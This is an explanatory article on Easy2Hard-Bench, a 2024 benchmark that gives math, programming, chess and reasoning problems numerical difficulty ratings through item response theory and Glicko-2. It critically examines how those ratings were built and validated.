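# Easy2Hard-Bench: numerical difficulty ratings for testing how language models generalize from easy to hard problems

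## What Easy2Hard-Bench contains and why it was made

Easy2Hard-Bench is a collection of 92,159 problems for testing language models, divided into six datasets, with each problem rated for difficulty from 0 to 1. It is meant to help researchers study whether training on easier problems carries over to harder ones when people can check a model's answers only on the easier ones. The problems come from mathematics competitions, programming contests, chess puzzles and three older reasoning benchmarks. Ding, Deng and colleagues introduced the collection in *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Seven of the eleven authors worked at the University of Maryland, and the core of the team came from Furong Huang's research group there. The others were at Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon, Caltech and Microsoft.

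### Training on easy problems, testing on hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model trained on easier problems does on harder ones of the same kind. Far fewer people can mark an olympiad solution than a school arithmetic exercise, so reliable training labels are scarcer for hard problems, where they would help a model most.

Related work on weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. On language tasks, they typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. They describe easy-to-hard generalization as the case where the supervisor labels the easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabelled. The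 project page, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), lists simulating weak-to-strong generalization as one use of the collection.

Three of the benchmark's authors (Avi Schwarzschild, Tom Goldstein and Huang) had already studied easy-to-hard generalization in much smaller networks. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, on easy problems, then ran them for more repetitions on harder ones. One task was to compute prefix sums, which in this case track whether the number of 1s so far in a binary string is odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks with an effective depth of 48 layers solved about 35% of 40-bit strings, compared with 23% for ordinary feed-forward networks of the same depth. With extra repetitions, the recurrent networks solved over 90%. Results on mazes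 were similar. Networks trained on 9×9 grids solved about half of the 13×13 ones, and over 70% with five more repetitions.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) released the data for these tasks as a Python package in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, and others built on it. Networks in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) trained only on 9×9 mazes and solved some as large as 201×201. *DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks to learn algorithms, also starts from the question of whether networks can generalize from easy problems to hard ones.

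Experimenters can make string and maze problems harder by using longer strings or bigger grids, and a program can generate as many as they need. Chess puzzles can't be scaled this way, so the 2021 experiments used ratings from Lichess, a free chess server that rates its puzzles by how players fare against them. The networks trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and were tested on 100,000 rated above it. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) still uses a similar split, training below 1,600 and testing between 1,600 and 2,000. Most problems that people give language models are like chess puzzles in this respect. Experimenters can't make a word problem or a programming task harder by a known amount, so they need some other measure to separate easy problems from hard ones.

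### Earlier kinds of difficulty label

The benchmarks available in 2024 had rather coarse measures of difficulty. MATH, a standard set of competition problems, has five difficulty levels. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, relies on the opinions of a few expert validators for each question. Other collections pair problems and mark the harder one, or infer difficulty from subject-specific features, such as the equations in a math problem.

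Ding and colleagues object that difficulty levels and pairwise orderings don't show in detail how difficulty varies across a dataset, and that subject features work only in domains people can easily interpret. With five levels, an experiment can have at most five training groups, and the top level can mix a merely laborious exercise with a problem that almost no one can solve. Ordering two problems doesn't show how far apart they are in difficulty.

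Their alternative is to rate a problem by who solves it, so a problem is hard if only strong test-takers get it right and easy if almost everybody does. The method can apply to both algebra and chess because it doesn't require a theory of what makes either difficult. It does require a large record of attempts, which strongly influenced what went into the collection. The authors chose chess, for example, because they found no comparable public record for Go, mazes or sudoku.

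### The six datasets

Three of the datasets, E2H-AMC, E2H-Codeforces and E2H-Lichess, are new and human-rated, meaning that their difficulty ratings come from people's results. The other three are existing benchmarks that lack accessible records of human attempts. Easy2Hard-Bench rates the problems in these model-rated sets using language models' results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public record of how thousands of open models answered standard benchmarks.

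| Dataset | Material | Training problems | Evaluation problems | Total | Whose results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | High-school mathematics competitions | 1,000 | 2,975 | 3,975 | Students |
| E2H-Codeforces | Programming contests | 3,663 | 4,000 | 7,663 | Contestants |
| E2H-Lichess | Chess puzzles | 71,763 | 5,000 | 76,763 | Chess players |
| E2H-GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | none | 1,319 | 1,319 | Language models |
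| E2H-ARC | School science questions | none | 1,172 | 1,172 | Language models |
| E2H-Winogrande | Commonsense sentence completion | none | 1,267 | 1,267 | Language models |

E2H-AMC covers three American competition series: the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), whose February round reaches olympiad level. For each problem, the organizers publish either the percentage of test-takers who solved it or the scores needed to compute that percentage. Ding and colleagues give an easy example from the AMC 10, which asks how many cupcakes two people can frost together in five minutes if one takes 20 seconds per cupcake and the other takes 30. Solving it takes two divisions and an addition (15 plus 10), and its difficulty rating is 0.134, near the 11th percentile of the set. A hard example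 from HMMT February asks how many different values a 16×16 table of integers can have if no row or column has more than four. Solving it requires an argument about how rows and columns constrain one another, and its rating is 0.784, at the 89th percentile.

Codeforces is a competitive programming website that publishes the submissions to each problem and each contestant's rating history. One of the easiest problems in the paper, rated 0.062, is to find the smallest integer greater than *n* that is divisible by *k*. In a much harder one, rated 0.583, every pair of points in a network is connected, and each connection has a weight computed from the binary digits of the numbers at its two ends. The programmer has to find the set of connections with the lowest total weight that still joins all the points.

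The chess puzzles make up five sixths of the collection. Lichess extracts them automatically from real games using Stockfish, a chess engine. In an easy example, rated 0.072, White's queen captures on f7 for checkmate. In one rated 0.418, Black should trade knights, a move that does not look best to a player who looks only one step ahead.

The model-rated sets add new ratings to existing problems. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. A low-rated one (0.173) requires adding up some fruit and subtracting two pieces, and a high-rated one (0.756) requires finding the number of sheep on a farm where the sheep and geese have 70 legs and 20 heads in total. ARC has multiple-choice science questions, such as which of four lists of elements contains only metals (0.291). Each Winogrande item is a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it. In one example (0.599), a maid took a blanket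 from Lawrence but left Nick's because one of them was very hot.

The datasets share a scale from 0 to 1, but a higher rating means a harder problem only within the same dataset. The programming problem rated 0.583 is at about the 90th percentile of E2H-Codeforces, while an HMMT November problem rated 0.587 is only at the 70th percentile of E2H-AMC. In E2H-Lichess, a rating of 0.418 is at the 89th percentile. A chess puzzle with a lower rating than an algebra problem is therefore not necessarily easier.

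### What the filters remove

Ding and colleagues filtered the mathematics competition problems mostly because an automatic grader needs one short answer to compare against. They dropped proof problems, problems with several correct answers, problems whose answer has no numerical value, and problems that make no sense without an external image. Some geometry problems remain, including a 2008 AMC 8 problem about nested triangles, with its figure written as drawing code.

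The AMC papers are multiple choice, but Easy2Hard-Bench removes the answer options so that a model has to produce the answer itself. It also leaves out questions that make no sense without the options. Models therefore face a slightly different task from the students whose results produced the ratings, because the students could eliminate options or guess.

Easy2Hard-Bench keeps a Codeforces problem only if it has at least one accepted Python solution and at least one test case whose input and output are both complete. Good test cases matter because a wrong program can pass inadequate tests, a known fault of APPS, an earlier programming benchmark. The Python requirement probably removes more hard problems than easy ones, because Python runs slowly and some contest problems have time limits that only faster languages can comfortably meet.

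Easy2Hard-Bench includes only Lichess puzzles whose answer is a single move, because a combination of several moves would require the model and grader to take turns. The authors also resampled these puzzles to even out the types, so the mix differs from the one on the Lichess site.

### Records, splits and upkeep

Each record gives the problem, its answer, its difficulty rating, the uncertainty of that rating and the problem's percentile within the dataset. For example, the third problem of the 2012 AMC 12A, about how much clay a larger box can hold, has a rating of 0.205 with an uncertainty of 0.024, which puts it near the 19th percentile. The E2H-AMC records also list the percent correct (83.82 for the clay problem) as "item difficulty", even though a higher value means an easier problem. They also include a range from the 1-to-10 scale that the Art of Problem Solving wiki uses to grade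 competitions. The model-rated sets instead give the average accuracy of the selected language models.

E2H-AMC and E2H-Codeforces also have a yes-or-no field for whether each problem already appears in MATH or APPS, respectively. Researchers can use it to exclude those problems, which a model is more likely to have seen in training. Chess records are much longer than the others, at about 1,600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) compared with about 100 for a mathematics problem. Each one describes a position in several notations and includes Stockfish's evaluations of the moves that led to it.

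The datasets assign more problems to evaluation than to training. The authors aimed for roughly 2,500 to 5,000 evaluation problems per new dataset, enough to distinguish small differences in difficulty without making a test run too expensive. This leaves only 1,000 training problems in E2H-AMC. The model-rated sets have no training part, so anyone who wants to train on their rated problems has to hold back some of the evaluation problems for that purpose.

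Outsiders would have trouble rebuilding the collection from scratch. According to the paper's datasheet, the authors did not save the raw data separately, and their processing software was not available when the datasheet was written. The paper's appendix also lists the data fields under the wrong datasets, with the chess fields under E2H-AMC, for instance. They are listed correctly on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files. The paper also names two different licences, one that permits commercial use and one that does not. The Hugging Face page gives the permissive one, CC BY-SA 4.0.

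The same datasheet describes plans for new problems and corrections, probably in two updates a year. The public history of *Easy2Hard-Bench* shows little sign of these updates. By February 2025 it contained 21 changes, all by one contributor. The data folders had not changed for eight months, since about the time of release, and only the description was more recent. In May 2025 the chess files were still unrevised, eleven months after Furong Huang's Lab at UMD uploaded them. A later listing under the account furonghuang-lab shows 92.2 thousand rows, which matches the original 92,159.

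## How the difficulty ratings are computed

### Why percent correct is not enough

In 2006 the AMC 10B and the AMC 12B shared a problem about coffee. Joe drinks two ounces of his coffee and then adds two ounces of cream. JoAnn adds two ounces of cream first, stirs, and then drinks two ounces. Students had to find the ratio of the cream left in the two cups. 28.1% of students solved it on the AMC 10B and 46.6% on the AMC 12B, which is open to students two grades older.

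Percent correct therefore depends on who took the test as well as on the problem. Both copies of the coffee problem are in E2H-AMC because the removal of duplicates missed them. Their difficulty ratings are 0.228 and 0.245. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty of either rating, so in this case the method has corrected for the older students.

The correction requires an estimate of the test-takers' ability, which Easy2Hard-Bench gets using two methods. Item response theory (IRT) suits tests where each person's ability stays roughly fixed, and the benchmark uses it for E2H-AMC and the three model-rated sets. Glicko-2, a rating system for players, suits websites where people improve over the years, and the benchmark uses it for E2H-Codeforces and E2H-Lichess.

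### Item response theory

IRT estimates test-takers' ability and problems' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. The version behind Easy2Hard-Bench is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a test-taker solves a problem, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing the right answer. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and they affect P only through the difference between them.

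Suppose c is 0.2, the chance of guessing right among five options. A student whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.60, of answering correctly. For a student two units below the difficulty, the second term shrinks to about 0.10, so the probability is about 0.30. For a student two units above, it is about 0.90. The probability never falls below 0.2, even for a very weak student.

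Easy2Hard-Bench doesn't report its values of c, and 0.2 can't be right for every AMC problem. Only 1.94% of students solved the last problem of the 2005 AMC 12A, far fewer than random guessing would produce, so c has to be close to zero for problems like it. Students have a reason not to guess because the AMC 12 gives some credit for a blank answer.

IRT models differ in how many numbers describe each problem. The simplest, 1PL, uses only difficulty. The 2PL model adds discrimination, usually written a, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty and so controls how sharply a problem separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In this model, when a is 1, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. When a is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. The 3PL model adds guessing, and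 4PL adds a ceiling on the success rate for problems that even the strongest test-takers sometimes fail.

The authors tried all four and report that 1PL, with or without guessing, worked best, though they give no figures from the comparison. They dropped the ceiling because every problem is solvable in principle. They dropped discrimination on the assumption that it doesn't vary among problems in the same dataset, and fixed it at 1. (The appendix has "b = 1" at this point, evidently a slip for a.)

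The assumption of equal discrimination is doubtful for real problems, but it has practical advantages. E2H-AMC has only one percentage per problem, which can't determine both a difficulty and a discrimination. Letting discrimination vary would also make a single rating harder to interpret. If one problem's curve is steeper than another's, the two curves can cross, and the first problem is then harder for weak students and easier for strong ones. With equal discrimination and an equal chance of guessing, problems have the same order of difficulty for every student.

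Easy2Hard-Bench fits the model with two Bayesian methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational Bayes. Both start from a prior guess about the unknown numbers and produce a range of values compatible with the results. The middle of the range is used as the rating, and its width measures the uncertainty.

### Placing different competitions on one scale

Normally, IRT starts from a table of which student solved which problem. For E2H-AMC the authors fitted it to percent correct instead.

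Without individual answers, students can't be tracked from one year to the next, and most sit a given contest only once anyway. Easy2Hard-Bench therefore assumes that students at each contest level are equally able every year. If AMC 12 entrants have become stronger since the early 2000s, recent problems will be rated easier than they are.

A harder difficulty is comparing contests with different entrants. The clay-box problem from the 2012 AMC 12A had 83.8% correct. The first problem in the Guts round of HMMT February 2023, a team event, had 83.6%. It asks for the smallest possible value of b^a if a and b are positive integers and a^b = 2^2023. (The answer is 1, because b can be 1.)

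With guessing left out and each group treated as a single typical entrant, the IRT formula reduces to

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

This gives a gap of 1.64 for the clay problem and 1.63 for the HMMT problem, so each problem's difficulty is about 1.6 units below the ability of its own entrants. The percentages don't measure how much more able the HMMT teams are than the AMC students, because adding three units to the ability of every HMMT team and to the difficulty of every HMMT problem would leave all the predicted percentages unchanged.

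The missing information comes from the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) wiki's 1-to-10 scale, which Easy2Hard-Bench calls a reference standard for estimating difficulty across competitions. The scale puts the first half of an AMC 12 at 1.5 to 2 and the February Guts round at 4 to 6.5. The fitted difficulties on this scale are 2.02 for the clay problem and 4.88 for the HMMT problem, which become final ratings of 0.205 and 0.665. Since the percentages are almost identical, nearly all of the 0.46 difference in final ratings comes from where the AoPS scale places the two contests.

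The last problem of the 2005 AMC 12A, which 1.94% of students solved, has a rating of 0.375. The ratings of an AMC 12 problem that 84% of students solve and one that 2% solve therefore differ by only 0.17, much less than the difference between the two contests.

Easy2Hard-Bench doesn't explain exactly how the AoPS ranges enter the fit. The ranges are not strict limits, since the estimate for the clay problem is slightly above its range and those for several late AMC 10 problems are about 2.5, well below their range of 3.5 to 4.5. The ranges probably matter most for problems that nobody solved, because zero percent correct would by itself push the estimated difficulty towards infinity. No team solved problem 27 of the February Guts round in either 2016 or 2018, and both problems have an estimate of exactly 6.5, the top of their range.

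The coffee problem suggests that the AMC 10 and AMC 12 are about the right distance apart, but the placement of the AIME is less convincing. Only 1.94% of entrants solved a 2005 AMC 12A problem on counting the equilateral triangles whose corners lie in a 3×3×3 grid of points. It is rated 0.375, below the 0.486 given to the second problem of the 2020 AIME I, which 88.4% of entrants solved. AIME entrants are stronger on average, because students qualify through high AMC scores, but this probably isn't enough to justify the order. Roughly the top 5% of AMC 12 entrants qualify, so even if everyone who solved the triangle problem did, they would make up at most about two fifths of the qualifiers from that contest, well below 88.4%. If ability at each level is constant across years, as Easy2Hard-Bench assumes, the triangle problem is the harder of the two.

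### Glicko-2 for programming and chess

Codeforces contestants enter many contests and improve between them, so the assumption of fixed ability doesn't suit them. They also choose which problems to attempt. If mostly strong programmers attempt a hard problem, its success rate can be as high as an easy problem's. Codeforces records each contestant's rating over time, which gives an estimate of their ability at each attempt.

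Glicko-2 is based on Elo, the system that chess organizations have long used to rate players. It gives each player a rating, a deviation (how uncertain the rating is) and a volatility (how much the player's results fluctuate over time). Easy2Hard-Bench treats each attempt at a problem as a game between the solver and the problem, which the problem wins if the attempt fails. A problem's rating is used as its difficulty, and problems that beat strong solvers get high ratings.

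The expected score, or the problem's chance of winning, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(r − s)/400))

where r is the problem's rating and s is the solver's. The factor g is close to 1 if the solver's rating is well established and smaller if it is uncertain, so that a game against a little-known opponent counts for less. This is the same curve as in IRT without guessing, and one IRT unit corresponds to about 174 rating points.

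After the game, the problem's new rating is

r′ = r + K(S − E)

S is 1 if the problem won and 0 if the solver did. K determines the size of the step:

K = q · g · D′², where 1/D′² = 1/D² + q²g²E(1 − E)

Here q is ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576, and D and D′ are the problem's deviations before and after the game. The more uncertain a rating is, the more it changes after each result.

Suppose a problem rated 1500 with a deviation of 200 is matched against a solver rated 1700 with a deviation of 30. The problem wins if the solver fails, which has a probability of only 0.24. K is about 185. If the problem wins, it gains 185 × 0.76 points and rises to about 1640. If it loses, it drops 185 × 0.24 points to about 1455. The unexpected result moves the rating about three times as far as the expected one. Either way, the problem's deviation shrinks from 200 to about 180. If its deviation had started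 at 50, the same win would have added only 11 points.

This example ignores volatility. The full method uses it to widen the deviation before each update, so that old results don't fix a player's rating permanently. This makes sense for people, whose skill changes as they learn or get out of practice. A programming problem stays the same, so its volatility more likely reflects changes in who attempts it or in how widely its solution is known.

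It is unclear how Easy2Hard-Bench applied all this to Codeforces, because the sentence that should describe it breaks off after "For the problems in E2H-Codeforces," and the next sentence is about Lichess. The starting rating of each problem is therefore unknown, as is the treatment of repeated submissions. If a contestant fails three times and then succeeds, this could count as three wins and a loss for the problem, or as one loss. Counting every submission would raise the ratings of problems with awkward details that people get wrong at first. Easy2Hard-Bench checked its estimates against the difficulty score that Codeforces publishes for each problem.

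E2H-Lichess takes its ratings from Lichess, which uses Glicko-2 to rate both players and puzzles. Easy2Hard-Bench converts the puzzle ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these ratings are much more certain than others. The queen checkmate on f7 has a rating of 0.072 with an uncertainty of 0.032. The puzzle in which Black should trade knights has a rating of 0.418 with an uncertainty of 0.194, which is larger than the standard deviation of all the ratings in the dataset (0.156). The uncertainty shrinks as more people attempt a puzzle, so a large value usually means that few people have tried it recently.

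### Language models as test-takers

The Open LLM Leaderboard had question-by-question results for more than 5,000 models, so IRT could use individual answers for the three datasets rated by model performance. This was not possible for E2H-AMC.

Guessing affects the three datasets differently. GSM8K answers are numbers, which are hard to guess. Most ARC questions have four options and Winogrande items have two, so the chances of guessing correctly are about 0.25 and 0.5. Models can't leave a question blank, because the leaderboard counts the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer. With the guessing parameter c at 0.5, a model two units below the difficulty of a Winogrande item still gets it right 56% of the time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence of ability, and fitting the difficulties takes many models to tell the items apart.

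If every model answers every question, 1PL without guessing puts the questions in the same order as the models' average accuracy. IRT changes only the spacing between them. Difficulty rises by about 0.75 units when a typical model's chance of answering correctly falls from 95% to 90%, but by only 0.20 when it falls from 55% to 50%. Differences among very easy or very hard questions therefore count for more than they would in a simple average.

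The choice of models can change the order of the questions. For each dataset, Easy2Hard-Bench selects a subset of the models whose average accuracy ranks the questions as closely as possible to human judgments of difficulty. Those judgments came from the same survey used to check the finished ratings, so the check is not independent.

Easy2Hard-Bench selects the subset of models by greedy search, which builds up a solution in small steps. For example, it might add whichever model most improves the agreement with people, then the next best, until no addition helps. This is manageable, whereas 5,000 models have far too many subsets to try them all. Greedy search can miss the best subset, because two models might improve the ranking together though neither does so alone. The paper doesn't describe the steps of its search or report how many models it kept.

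The ratings in the model-rated sets are based on language models' right and wrong answers, but people's opinions helped determine which models were included. A high rating in E2H-GSM8K means that a problem was hard for the selected models, which may not be typical of the leaderboard.

### What the 0-to-1 scale means

The last step is to rescale the estimates in each dataset separately, so that they run from 0 to 1. In E2H-AMC the published records follow a simple rule:

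rating = (estimate on the AoPS scale − 0.74) / 6.23

This turns the clay problem's 2.02 into 0.205 and the HMMT problem's 4.88 into 0.665. A rating of 0 corresponds to 0.74 on the AoPS scale and a rating of 1 to about 6.97, presumably the lowest and highest estimates in the dataset. A problem rated near 1 is among the hardest in E2H-AMC, but the AoPS scale continues to 10, and much harder competition problems exist. Adding some of those and rescaling would lower the ratings of most existing problems, even though their difficulty would be unchanged.

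Easy2Hard-Bench calls the ratings "standardized", but the term refers only to their shared range and format. Its example problems show how much the upper end of the scale varies between datasets.

| Dataset | Rating of an example problem | Percentile in its dataset |
|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | 0.784 | 89th |
| E2H-Codeforces | 0.583 | 90th |
| E2H-Lichess | 0.418 | 89th |
| E2H-GSM8K | 0.759 | 90th |
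| E2H-ARC | 0.972 | 94th |
| E2H-Winogrande | 0.942 | 90th |

The average rating is 0.331 in E2H-Codeforces and 0.437 in E2H-AMC, and the AMC ratings are more spread out. Defining "hard" as any rating above 0.5 would include a large part of the mathematics problems and a small part of the chess puzzles.

Percentiles avoid that trouble, and Easy2Hard-Bench uses equal-sized thirds of each dataset to compare models on easy, medium and hard problems. But a percentile only gives a problem's rank within its dataset. The hardest third of E2H-GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, while the hardest third of E2H-AMC consists largely of HMMT problems.

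Putting the datasets on a common scale would require something that links them, as the coffee problem links the AMC 10 and AMC 12. The human-rated datasets have no such link, because their results come from separate groups of students, programmers and chess players, with no record of the same people in all three. The model-rated datasets could have been linked, since the leaderboard tested the same models on GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, but Easy2Hard-Bench selected models and rescaled the ratings separately for each dataset.

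## Whether the ratings measure difficulty

### The human-rated sets

Ding and colleagues saw no need to verify the human-rated sets further, because those ratings already come from people's results in real contests and games. That is a good reason not to run an opinion survey, since a record of who solved a problem is better evidence of its difficulty than a guess about who would.

However, turning the results into ratings requires a statistical model, which can produce wrong ratings even if every result is accurate. The doubtful position of the AIME in E2H-AMC, for example, comes from the AoPS scale, not from students' answers. Results also depend on contest conditions. Students who run out of time miss the last AMC problems without trying them, which probably makes those problems look harder than they would without a time limit.

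The authors inspected a random sample of problems and describe four from each dataset. The E2H-AMC examples run from simple arithmetic to hard combinatorics, and their ratings rise accordingly. The AoPS difficulty ranges for the four contests rise in the same order, but those ranges helped produce the ratings, so this is weak confirmation. The examples are also near the 10th, 30th, 70th and 90th percentiles, so even quite inaccurate ratings would probably put them in the right order.

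The chess examples show how little this kind of inspection can prove. In a puzzle rated 0.163, Black's knight wins the queen with a fork (an attack on several pieces at once). In one rated harder, at 0.299, White's pawn captures a knight. Easy2Hard-Bench reports that this order is consistent with its authors' own analysis, though many players would expect the capture to be easier to see. The ratings may still be right, since players' results can reveal traps that a description misses, but then reading the puzzles is a poor way to check the ratings.

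The comparison with Codeforces' own difficulty scores is a better test, but Easy2Hard-Bench doesn't report how closely the two sets of numbers agree. The dataset's records include a "reference rating", apparently the official score, so users could calculate the agreement themselves.

### The student survey

The model-rated sets needed more checking, since a problem that many language models get wrong isn't necessarily hard for people. Fifty undergraduate and graduate students compared pairs of problems. Ten questionnaires each contained ten pairs from each dataset, for a total of 100 pairs per dataset. Five students judged each pair, and the majority decided which problem was harder.

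The students judged which of two problems an average high-school graduate would be less likely to answer correctly. The instructions listed things that tend to make a question harder, such as complex computations, advanced knowledge and misleading wording. The students did not have to solve either problem and were told to follow their intuition if they were unsure. The survey therefore measured how hard the problems looked to college students, which may differ from how often high-school graduates would fail them.

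In one GSM8K pair, the first problem asks how many marbles Maddison has if she starts with five boxes of 50 and gets 20 more. In the second, Seth gives half his stickers to Luis. Luis uses half of those and gives the rest to Kris, who keeps nine and gives the last seven to Rob. The reader has to work backwards to find how many stickers Seth had at the start. The marble problem is rated 0.190 and the sticker problem 0.759, and all five students judged the sticker problem harder.

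Matching accuracy, the share of pairs in which the ratings agreed with the majority of students, was 0.942 for GSM8K, 0.737 for ARC and 0.734 for Winogrande. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ARC and Winogrande scores are about what someone would get if they were told the students' choice for 47% of the pairs and guessed the rest.

When the ratings and the students disagreed about a pair of problems, the ratings typically put the two problems far apart. Easy2Hard-Bench defines a discrepancy for each pair, which is zero if the ratings agree with the students and otherwise equals the difference between the two ratings. The average over all pairs was 0.026 for GSM8K, 0.096 for ARC and 0.113 for Winogrande. Dividing each average by the share of pairs in disagreement gives an average rating difference of 0.37 to 0.45 for those pairs.

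### Why the survey figures are probably too high

The survey included only pairs whose average accuracy on the Open LLM Leaderboard differed by more than 0.1. Many random pairs would differ by less, and the ratings would presumably order them less reliably.

Easy2Hard-Bench then left out any pair whose ratings differed by less than the larger of their two uncertainties. This is reasonable for testing whether the clear differences are real, but it leaves finer distinctions untested, and those are the main advantage of numerical ratings over a few difficulty levels. The filter was probably stricter for GSM8K, whose example problems tend to have larger uncertainties. The sheep-and-geese problem is rated 0.756 with an uncertainty of 0.329, so a pair containing it would count only if the other problem were rated below 0.427. Some of GSM8K's advantage over the other datasets may come from this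 stricter filtering. The paper doesn't report how many pairs remained in each dataset.

The most serious problem is that Easy2Hard-Bench selected the models behind its ratings to match these same survey results. With thousands of models to choose from, a search can find some that fit the students' answers on 100 pairs by chance but would do worse on new pairs.

The ten questionnaires used different problems, so Easy2Hard-Bench could easily have selected the models using five questionnaires and tested the ratings on the other five, but it reports no such test. The matching accuracies therefore measure how well the ratings fit the survey, and may overstate how well they would predict another group's judgments. This possible overstatement matters most for ARC and Winogrande, where agreement was modest even after the selection.

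The authors attribute the weaker results to the subject matter. The amount of reasoning in an arithmetic problem is fairly easy to see, whereas ARC depends on scientific knowledge and Winogrande on a single step of common sense. Several students said they found questions in these two datasets hard to compare, and nobody reported this for GSM8K. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often the five students agreed with one another. If most votes were 3 to 2, the students had no clear view for the ratings to match. Frequent 5-to-0 votes against the ratings would mean that models and people find different questions hard.

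### GPT-4-Turbo as a judge

To check more pairs of problems, Easy2Hard-Bench used GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to judge 2,000 pairs from each dataset. The model scored the difficulty of both problems in a pair from 1 to 10, and its scores were averaged over three attempts. The check excluded pairs whose average scores differed by 2 or less and pairs whose benchmark ratings were too close together.

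| Dataset | Matching accuracy with students | Matching accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo | Rank correlation with GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-GSM8K | 0.942 | 0.836 | 0.612 |
| E2H-ARC | 0.737 | 0.616 | 0.218 |
| E2H-Winogrande | 0.734 | 0.597 | 0.164 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. By this measure, the ratings and GPT-4-Turbo broadly agree on GSM8K but show little agreement on the other two datasets.

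How much this counts against the ratings depends on whether GPT-4-Turbo is a fair stand-in for people, and Easy2Hard-Bench is inconsistent on that point. In the appendix, it reports that GPT-4-Turbo ranks problems much as the students did and concludes that the model is a valid surrogate. But it describes GPT-4-Turbo in the main text as poorly aligned with people on ARC and Winogrande, and in the limitations section as an unreliable proxy. The figures support the appendix's conclusion. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the students on 82.5% of the ARC pairs and 77.1% of the Winogrande pairs, slightly more than the ratings did. The filters kept different pairs in each comparison, so the small advantage may not be real, but these figures give no evidence that GPT-4-Turbo matched the students less well than the ratings did.

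Easy2Hard-Bench selected models to fit the students' judgments, not GPT-4-Turbo's, so the GPT-4-Turbo comparison is the closest thing in the paper to an independent test. Matching accuracy is 0.11 to 0.14 lower than in the survey for all three datasets. This could be because the selection inflated the survey figures, but GPT-4-Turbo's own mistakes could have the same effect.

The prompts may have caused some of those mistakes. The ARC and Winogrande prompts begin with a request for help with the difficulty of "math word problems", evidently copied from the GSM8K prompt, and then list criteria for science or common sense. GPT-4-Turbo, like the students, was judging how hard a problem looked, and it also saw the correct answers and a list of features to look for, such as the number of calculation steps.

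### Difficult for people or for models

A rating that agrees poorly with human judgment can still be useful. A researcher who trains language models may care more about what is hard for models, and in that case adjusting the ratings to match human opinion could make them worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, therefore left human judgments out. They applied IRT to leaderboard models' answers on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and ARC, using between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each. They then tested two newer Qwen3 models that had played no part in the ratings. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the problems to the hardest, so the ratings evidently measure something that carries over to other models.

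Ratings from a random quarter of the models also put the problems in nearly the same order as ratings from all of them, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998. This suggests that Easy2Hard-Bench didn't need to select models to get a stable order. The selection could still have distorted the ratings, because a small group chosen to agree with people can differ a good deal from a large random one. Comparing the GSM8K and ARC ratings with and without the selection would show how much it changed them.

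Kordi and colleagues also compared their ratings with several human measures of difficulty. These included school grade, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and answer. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of steps in GSM8K, and some were negative. In MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with the ratings. (The caption to the full results omits the 0.56 and describes answer length as consistently negative, so that figure is uncertain.)

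Easy2Hard-Bench concludes that models and people find different things difficult. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because none of its measures of human difficulty records how often people succeed. School grade mostly reflects when a topic is taught, and a long answer can be easy to write. The MATH problems also came only from the hardest of MATH's five levels, which leaves less variation for any measure to explain. A better comparison would use the success rates of people and models on the same problems, and E2H-AMC already has these rates for people.

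Still, some questions are much harder or easier for models than their grade level suggests. One third-grade question in ARC asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and one of the options is that it speeds up. The question is in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river is in the easiest tenth.

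### Errors in the answer key

When strong models fail a very easy question, the answer key may be wrong. A model that solves a mislabelled problem correctly gets no credit, so the problem looks extremely hard. On a multiple-choice test, weak models may even do better than strong ones, because they sometimes choose the listed answer by mistake. An IRT model with a discrimination parameter could detect this pattern, but one without it gives the mislabelled problem a high difficulty rating.

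Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest tenth of each dataset for such errors and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five wrong answers, less than 4% of the hardest group, which is too few to explain why the group as a whole is hard. E2H-GSM8K contains the same problems and presumably the same errors. These errors matter more if a researcher looks only at the very hardest problems, where a few bad labels can make up a large share of the remaining failures.

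A question can also be faulty even if its marked answer isn't clearly wrong. An ARC question rated 0.972 asks whether evaporation at the Earth's surface most likely causes the formation of glaciers, mountains, natural gas or limestone. Limestone can form when mineral-rich water evaporates, but evaporated water also falls as the snow that forms glaciers. Four of the five survey students who saw this question judged it the harder of its pair. A question can therefore be hard for models, and look hard to people, mainly because it is ambiguous.

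### Difficulty ratings inside models

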